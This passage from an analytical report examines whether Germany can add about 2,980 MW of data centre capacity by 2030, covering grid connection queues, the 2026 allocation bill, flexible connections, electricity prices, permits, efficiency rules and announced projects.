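If the grid has no spare capacity, the grid operator has to expand it first. Such work often takes eight to twelve years, according to the federal government's 2026 bill on grid connections, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts*. At that pace, a data centre that had to wait for an expansion begun in 2026 would get its power between 2034 and 2038. The 2030 target therefore depends almost entirely on places where the grid already has spare capacity or will soon gain it from work that is well under way.

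Frankfurt is the hardest case. The city and its surroundings have more than a third of German data centre capacity, and the government says the region is running short of land and grid connections. Press reports say that Frankfurt's utility expects few large new connections before the mid-2030s, which is consistent with the government's figure of eight to twelve years. To keep its market share, the region would have to take about 1,000 of the 2,980 MW that Germany wants to add, but much of that will probably have to go elsewhere.

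### Why the queue is so long

Grid operators have mostly allocated connections on a first-come, first-served basis, known in German as the *Windhundprinzip*, or greyhound principle. The Bundesrat complains in its *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsgesetzes* (2026) that operators often do this with little regard for the effect on the regional grid.

The system broke down when developers of large batteries began applying for grid connections in huge numbers. A battery earns money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, which requires a strong connection. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a 2007 regulation on connecting power stations also applied to large batteries. According to the German Datacenter Association's 2025 position paper, *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*,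 the ruling gave batteries priority without any check that a project was serious. The transmission operators then had requests for 204 GW of batteries, compared with about 1.6 GW in operation.

By August 2026, requests to connect batteries had risen to about 250 GW at the transmission operators and 400 GW across the whole grid. That is more than 130 times the connection power of all German data centres. The government expects developers to build only a fraction of these batteries, but operators still have to process the requests. According to heise online, many operators complain that they have to plan the grid for "phantom projects".

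Parliament missed an early chance to fix this in November 2025, when the Bundestag didn't follow the Bundesrat's recommendation to exclude batteries above 100 MW from the 2007 regulation. The energy association BDEW warned that new industrial connections could be delayed until well into the 2030s, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Bundestag adopts amendment to energy law*. The government changed the regulation at the end of the year, but operators still lacked a good way of choosing between the remaining applicants.

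Suppose a substation has 200 MW to spare. A battery developer without any land asks for 150 MW, and a month later a data centre company with a site and a building permit asks for 120 MW. Under the greyhound principle, the battery developer gets its 150 MW and the data centre has to wait, possibly for years, until the developer builds or gives up. If the operator served the most advanced project first, the data centre would get its 120 MW and the battery developer could still have 80 MW.

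The industry wants this second method, which it calls "first ready, first served". The German Datacenter Association would require applicants to control their land, show a realistic schedule, prove that they can pay, and put down a deposit that later counts towards the connection. It rejects dividing scarce capacity in proportion to the requests. Under that approach, if companies asked for 900 MW where 300 MW was free, each would get a third of its request, and a 150 MW gigafactory would get 50 MW.

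### The new allocation rules

Under the government's bill, the transmission operators would design a common procedure and the Bundesnetzagentur would have to confirm it. The operators could favour some requests over others and reserve capacity for projects they expect. Distribution operators could adopt the same principles. Grid operators would also have to publish monthly maps of free capacity at important substations, so that developers could check for room without filing a request.

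The bill lists seven criteria that operators may use to set priorities, including grid security, legal expansion targets, official planning scenarios and whether a project can go elsewhere. It doesn't give data centres priority as such. The legal targets are of limited help to them because Germany's data centre strategy isn't binding law. A more useful criterion is whether a state or municipality has designated the land in its plans. If the government turned its concept for preferred data centre areas into such designations, it could help developers with both land and grid connections.

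Another provision would let a grid operator reduce a customer's connection if the customer hasn't used all of its agreed power for more than five years and probably never will. The operator could reduce it to the highest level measured in that time, but would have to give a year's notice and take planned expansions into account. This could affect a gigafactory that secures 150 MW but never gets beyond its first phase. It would free little capacity by 2030, though, since a connection that opens in 2027 couldn't be reduced before 2032.

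Grid capacity would become available much faster if developers could keep their reservations only while their projects progressed. The bill requires this, but only for connections at medium voltage or at the substations that feed the medium-voltage grid. Most large data centres connect at higher voltages, where any such requirement would depend on the grid operators' own procedures.

When the cabinet approved the bill on 29 July, Bitkom (2026) said that it went in the right direction but had serious design flaws. Bitkom wants data centres and mobile phone masts to have priority as critical infrastructure. The Bundesrat objected that the bill contains no real measures to speed up grid expansion (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesrat übt Kritik am Netzpaket*, 2026). That objection is serious for the 2030s, but better use of the existing grid matters more for the 2030 target because most new lines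 would come too late.

The bill is now late as well. The governing parties dropped a vote planned for mid-October because they still disagreed (Wiedemann, *Energienovellen*, 2026). On 30 November they announced a compromise that also covered grid bottlenecks, though with a reservation (Rhein-Zeitung, *Energie*, 2026). On 3 December, the conservative members of parliament were still defending their changes against the economy ministry, which their own party runs (Wiedemann, *Energiepaket*, 2026). The same day, dpa-AFX reported that the Bundestag would not pass the package the following week (*ROUNDUP Hängepartie um Energiepaket*, 2026).

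Under the August draft, the transmission operators would have to submit their procedure by 1 January 2027. Once the regulator confirmed it, they would have three months to apply it. Even if parliament passed the bill early in the new year and the regulator worked quickly, the first data centres would probably not benefit before mid-2027.

### Connections with limits

A flexible connection agreement lets a customer connect before the grid can supply the full power at all times. The customer accepts a lower limit, either permanently or for certain periods. German law has provided for such contracts since 2025 but doesn't specify their contents, so the government wants the industry to develop standard ones. The new bill would let transmission operators require such an agreement where capacity is demonstrably short, if the regulator approves the limit. A developer could avoid the agreement by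 paying to remove the bottleneck, but would then have to wait for the work to be done.

Take a 150 MW data centre at a substation that can guarantee only 90 MW. The shortage occurs mainly on winter evenings, for at most 500 hours a year, and the full 150 MW is available the rest of the time. With a flexible agreement, the company connects now and keeps to 90 MW during those hours. If it would otherwise have run at full power all year, it loses:

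(150 − 90) MW × 500 hours = 30,000 megawatt-hours, or 2.3 per cent of its yearly consumption

The cost is tolerable too. In the earlier example, a chip with 70 per cent utilisation and a price of €7 an hour earned the operator a profit of about €11,200 a year. If the chips above the 90 MW limit lost 500 hours, the profit on each would drop to about €9,000. Without the agreement, the operator couldn't run those chips at all until the grid was expanded.

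This works best for AI training, which can pause for a few hours and continue from a saved state. It is much harder for a colocation operator, who can't switch off a bank's servers. The German Datacenter Association says data centres run around the clock and have only limited flexibility. That is true of most existing ones, but less true of the AI sites Germany most wants to add. On-site batteries could also supply power during short limits. To replace 60 MW for four hours, the company in the example would need a 240 megawatt-hour battery.

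A permanent limit that rises in steps would suit a gigafactory particularly well, since the site needs much less power in phase 1 than at full size. But the bidder's plan for the full size would be credible only if the later steps had firm dates.

### Former industrial sites

The government hopes to avoid part of the problem by reusing the sites of old power stations, mines and factories. These often have roads, water and a strong grid connection, and building on them uses less farmland. Schwarz Digits is building on the site of a former lignite power station in Lübbenau, Brandenburg. heise online reports that the necessary grid connection is already there.

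Not every former coal region is so convenient. The government lists the Rhenish mining area, west of Cologne, as a good location for the grid. Yet businesses there wait up to 15 years for a connection, according to Jendrischik (2026), in *Rheinisches Revier*. Both may be right. Old power stations sit on very strong transmission lines, while most local businesses depend on the distribution grid, which may be full. A 150 MW data centre next to a former power station could then get its power sooner than a bakery that wants an electric oven a few kilometres away. (A very large data centre can also afford its own substation.)

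It is uncertain how much capacity such sites could provide by 2030. The government did not say how many sites or megawatts its planned preferred areas would include. The best sites also attract battery developers and manufacturers, so the site of a closed power station may not be available.

### Electricity prices

German electricity prices, including network charges, are in the highest third internationally, according to the government. Differences between countries are clearest in wholesale prices, which exclude taxes and network charges. The table below gives approximate averages for 2024. Its last column shows the difference in annual electricity cost, compared with Germany, for an AI site that uses one terawatt-hour a year, about what a 150 MW site would consume at three quarters of full power.

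| | Wholesale price per megawatt-hour, 2024 | Saving compared with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €79 | – |
| France | €58 | €21 million a year |
| Finland | €46 | €33 million a year |
| United States | €35 | €44 million a year |

These prices can change a lot from year to year. Electricity cost more in France than in Germany in 2022, when many French nuclear reactors were out of service. Prices also vary widely by region within the Nordic countries and the United States. A company choosing a site in 2026 would look at current long-term contracts rather than 2024 averages.

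In eco's *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026), the industry alliance's spokesperson, Béla Waldhauser, says that international competitiveness "hinges on the price of electricity" and asks for concrete measures. This seems exaggerated for an AI centre. In the earlier cost example, an hour on one chip cost €5.20 at 70 per cent utilisation, including €0.60 for electricity. Electricity that was €21 per megawatt-hour cheaper, as in France, would save about 10 cents, or 2 per cent. The American price would save about 4 per cent. Because chips are so expensive, how soon and how fully a company can use them matters more than the price of electricity.

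The argument is stronger for colocation operators, who don't buy the computers, so electricity is a much larger share of their costs. It also applies to very large training sites, which would go to Finland if land, permits and connections were equally good there.

The German government already lowers the price of electricity somewhat. It pays for renewable energy support from the federal budget instead of charging electricity users. It also spends €6.5 billion on transmission costs in 2026 (Bayern Innovativ, *Bundestag approves subsidy for grid fees*, 2025). Spread evenly over all German consumption, that would be about €12 per megawatt-hour, although the benefit differs between customers.

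The other obvious way to cut costs is to lower the electricity tax. The German Datacenter Association puts the standard rate at €20.50 per megawatt-hour and the EU minimum at €0.50, and wants data centres to pay the minimum, as some manufacturers do. That would save the site in the table €20 million a year, almost as much as paying French wholesale prices would. The government didn't include this tax cut in its strategy.

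### Compensation for carbon costs

The government did promise to seek electricity price compensation for data centres. Under the EU's emissions trading system, a power station needs a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it passes the cost on in the price of electricity. Member states can refund part of this cost to companies that might otherwise leave the EU.

Suppose the power station that sets the price emits 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and a carbon permit costs €70 a tonne. The carbon cost is then €42 per megawatt-hour. If the government refunded 60 per cent of that cost, a site using one terawatt-hour a year would get about €25 million a year. For comparison, Germany would spend at most €40 million a year on computing time from a large gigafactory in phase 1.

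Because such a refund is state aid, the Commission publishes a list of the sectors that may receive it. It can recognise other sectors if they provide data showing that they exceed certain thresholds. In March 2026, data centres weren't on the list and, according to heise online, were also missing from a separate EU list of industries whose electricity prices governments may subsidise. Until the Commission agrees, a developer can't count on either kind of support.

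It is reasonable to include AI training in the compensation, because companies can easily move training to another continent. The case for ordinary data centres is weaker, since many have to be near their customers. Much of the competition also comes from France and the Nordic countries. The compensation is meant to stop companies from leaving the EU, so the risk of a move from Frankfurt to Finland doesn't justify it.

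### Land and permits

German planning law has no special rules for data centres. The law firm Slaughter and May says in a guide for investors that authorities decide each case individually, mainly according to how much noise and pollution the site would cause. A quiet data centre can go in an ordinary commercial area, while one with large backup generators may need an industrial area. To avoid disputes over which type of area a site needs, municipalities and developers often agree on a special area for data centres.

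A large data centre usually needs a local zoning plan, which only the municipality can adopt. Without a plan, a data centre inside a town has to fit in with its surroundings, which a very large one rarely does. Outside built-up areas, the law gives data centres no privileged status, so permission is hard to get there too. A council can therefore usually prevent a large data centre by not adopting a plan.

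The developer then needs a building permit, which takes up to about six months. If the backup generators have a thermal input above 50 MW, they also need an emissions permit. A diesel generator turns roughly 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity, so 50 MW of thermal input produces about 20 MW of electrical power, enough for a data centre with about 14 MW of computers at average German efficiency. Almost any gigafactory would therefore need an emissions permit, even in its first phase, unless it used another kind of backup.

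Slaughter and May says the emissions permit typically takes seven months if the application is complete, whereas the German Datacenter Association says generator permits often take more than a year. The association blames authorities that interpret the rules differently and treat emergency generators like machines that run all the time. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but both figures could be right, since many applications are presumably incomplete at first.

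Other countries have gone further in speeding up permits. The association cites the Spanish region of Aragón, where one authority handles all permits for important projects in about eight months instead of two to three years. It wants Germany to declare data centres a matter of overriding public interest, which would give them more legal weight against competing concerns. The federal government plans only to review existing procedures and exchange good examples with the states.

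Faster permits wouldn't solve the problem of unwilling municipalities. A council has to consider the grid as well as residents' objections. If a data centre takes the last 100 MW at the local substation, a factory that wants to replace its gas furnaces with electric ones may have to wait for years. The planned change to the trade tax would give councils a better reason to agree, but some will reasonably prefer the factory.

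The EU's Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 18 November 2026 that sets the first permit deadlines for transmission and distribution projects, according to *Genehmigungen im EU-Netzpaket* (2026). The deal also covers storage and charging stations. It could shorten the wait for new lines in the 2030s but would come too late for most of the capacity that Germany wants by 2030.

### The Energy Efficiency Act

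Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets stricter rules for data centres than EU law requires. One rule limits power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy consumption to that of its computers. The German average is 1.43, but data centres that open from July 2026 must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. They must also pass on at least 10 per cent of their energy for reuse as heat, or 20 per cent if they open from July 2028, although there are exceptions.

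Operators complain that the PUE depends on how full a data centre is. For example, a data centre might have computers that use 10 MW at full load, and cooling and other systems that always use 1 MW plus a tenth of what the computers use.

- Full: (10 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.2
- 30 per cent full: (3 + 1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 1.43

A building that meets the limit when full misses it by a wide margin when nearly empty, even if the operator has done nothing wrong. The industry therefore wants the law to use the building's design value. eco says the government announced this change in a January draft of its strategy but promised only "more pragmatic" requirements in the final version.

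The Left Party criticised the PUE from the opposite direction, pointing out that it makes a data centre look better when its computers use more electricity. If an operator with 10 MW of computers and 2 MW of cooling installed chips that cut the computers' consumption to 5 MW, and the cooling stayed the same, total consumption would fall from 12 MW to 7 MW but the PUE would worsen from 1.2 to 1.4. The government replied that it plans no measures aimed only at the computers' consumption, because operators already have a financial interest in reducing it. That is plausible for a company that pays for its own electricity and chips, but less so for a colocation operator that bills its tenants for their power.

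Waste heat can be hard to reuse because a data centre has to go where there is a grid connection, and there may be no district heating network nearby. The government wants the law to take this into account. It also found that operators who give their heat away may still have to pay tax on it, and it promised to look for a solution with the Commission.

On 24 June 2026, the government adopted its bill to amend the Act. According to its July answer to the Left Party, the amendment tightens the PUE requirement further while making some other rules more practical. A tighter limit could still be easier to meet if the law changed how PUE is measured. The bill also contains the trade-secret exception that the Left Party had criticised, and it would require companies that run computers in someone else's data centre to help the operator collect the required data.

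The bill was still in parliament at the end of July, and Bitkom (2026) was still asking for changes on 25 September. A developer planning a site should check whether the bill has since passed. Until it takes effect, the 2023 rules apply, including the 1.2 limit for new data centres.

### Electricity, water and climate

The Left Party also objects more generally that doubling capacity would require many new data centres, with consequences for electricity, water and land. The government replied that German data centres are efficient, that the German grid has a high share of renewable energy, that emissions trading covers the electricity data centres use, and that the expansion serves digital sovereignty. It gave no figures for water or land.

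The government forecasts that data centres will use 31 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 and 80 in 2045. (heise online gives 84 terawatt-hours for 2030, which looks like a long-term forecast with the wrong year.) At about 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the recent German average, the additional 10 terawatt-hours by 2030 would cause 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year. That is around half a per cent of Germany's total, and the emissions would fall as the grid gets cleaner.

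The argument about emissions trading is mostly correct. The EU limits the total number of emission permits, so if data centres use more electricity, permits become more expensive and someone else has to emit less. But other industries and households then bear part of the cost, and the system doesn't cover emissions from making chips outside Europe.

Operators can meet the January 2027 renewable power requirement by buying certificates, even if their data centres run on coal power on a windless night. Buying power from new wind and solar farms would do more for the climate, and the government has promised talks between data centre and energy companies about long-term contracts to do this.

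The shortage of grid connections could make the climate problem worse. The government notes that some companies want to generate part of their own power from fossil fuels because they can't get a large enough connection. SpaceXAI did this for Colossus 2. Generating power this way would be one of the fastest ways to add capacity in Germany by 2030, but it would fit badly with the renewable requirement and the strategy's promotion of sustainable data centres.

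Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling can use a great deal of water, while closed systems use little but often need more electricity. The government wants a planned EU rating scheme to take water into account. Until then, water use is mainly a matter for the municipality and the local water authority, so decisions could easily differ between two towns in the same state.

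### What companies are building

Germany would need 2,980 MW of additional connection power by 2030, and the best-known projects cover only a small part of it. The table uses the companies' own announcements. Where a company gave no power figure, the estimate is based on €33 million per megawatt, the approximate cost of Colossus 2 including its chips.

| Project | Announced | Investment | Power |
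|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, Lübbenau | November 2025 | €11 billion | 200 MW initially |
| Google, mainly near Frankfurt | November 2025 | €5.5 billion by 2029 | about 170 MW (estimate) |
| Microsoft, Rhineland and Frankfurt area | February 2024 | €3.2 billion by the end of 2025 | about 100 MW (estimate) |

The total is about 470 MW, or 16 per cent of what Germany needs. A 150 MW gigafactory would raise that to 21 per cent. Telekom's expanded centre in Munich hardly changes the share, since it will have only 20 MW altogether.

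The estimates for Google and Microsoft are very rough. Ordinary servers cost less per megawatt than AI chips, so the same money could buy more capacity, but Google's sum also includes things other than data centres. Some of Microsoft's capacity may already be in the 2025 figure of 2,980 MW and so not count towards the increase.

Only the Schwarz project has both a stated power figure and construction that has clearly begun. The company broke ground in November 2025 and plans to finish the first stage by the end of 2027. So 200 MW of the 470 MW is under construction, and the rest is an estimate from investment plans. Many colocation companies are also expanding, so Germany is building more than 200 MW, but the government has no complete list of projects. A developer's announcement shouldn't count as capacity until the company has a grid connection and a permit, and preferably a building site.

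Companies have proposed enough projects. The latest draft of the grid development plan puts data centre consumption at 78 to 116 terawatt-hours in its scenarios for 2037 and 2045, roughly four to five times the 2025 level. These figures are based on what large electricity users have reported to the grid operators. Some of the reported projects will never be built, and a developer may have reported the same one in several places. Still, the figures suggest that a shortage of grid connections is more likely than a shortage of proposals to make Germany miss its 2030 target.

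If a developer starts in December 2026 on land with an available grid connection but no zoning plan, and the plan takes 18 months, the permits seven and construction 24, the data centre would open in January 2031. With a suitable zoning plan, it could open in the middle of 2029. Developers can shorten the timeline by running some steps in parallel, and the German Datacenter Association wants authorities to allow more of that. But most of the capacity that Germany will have in 2030 has to come from sites that already have land and power, or will get them in the next two years.
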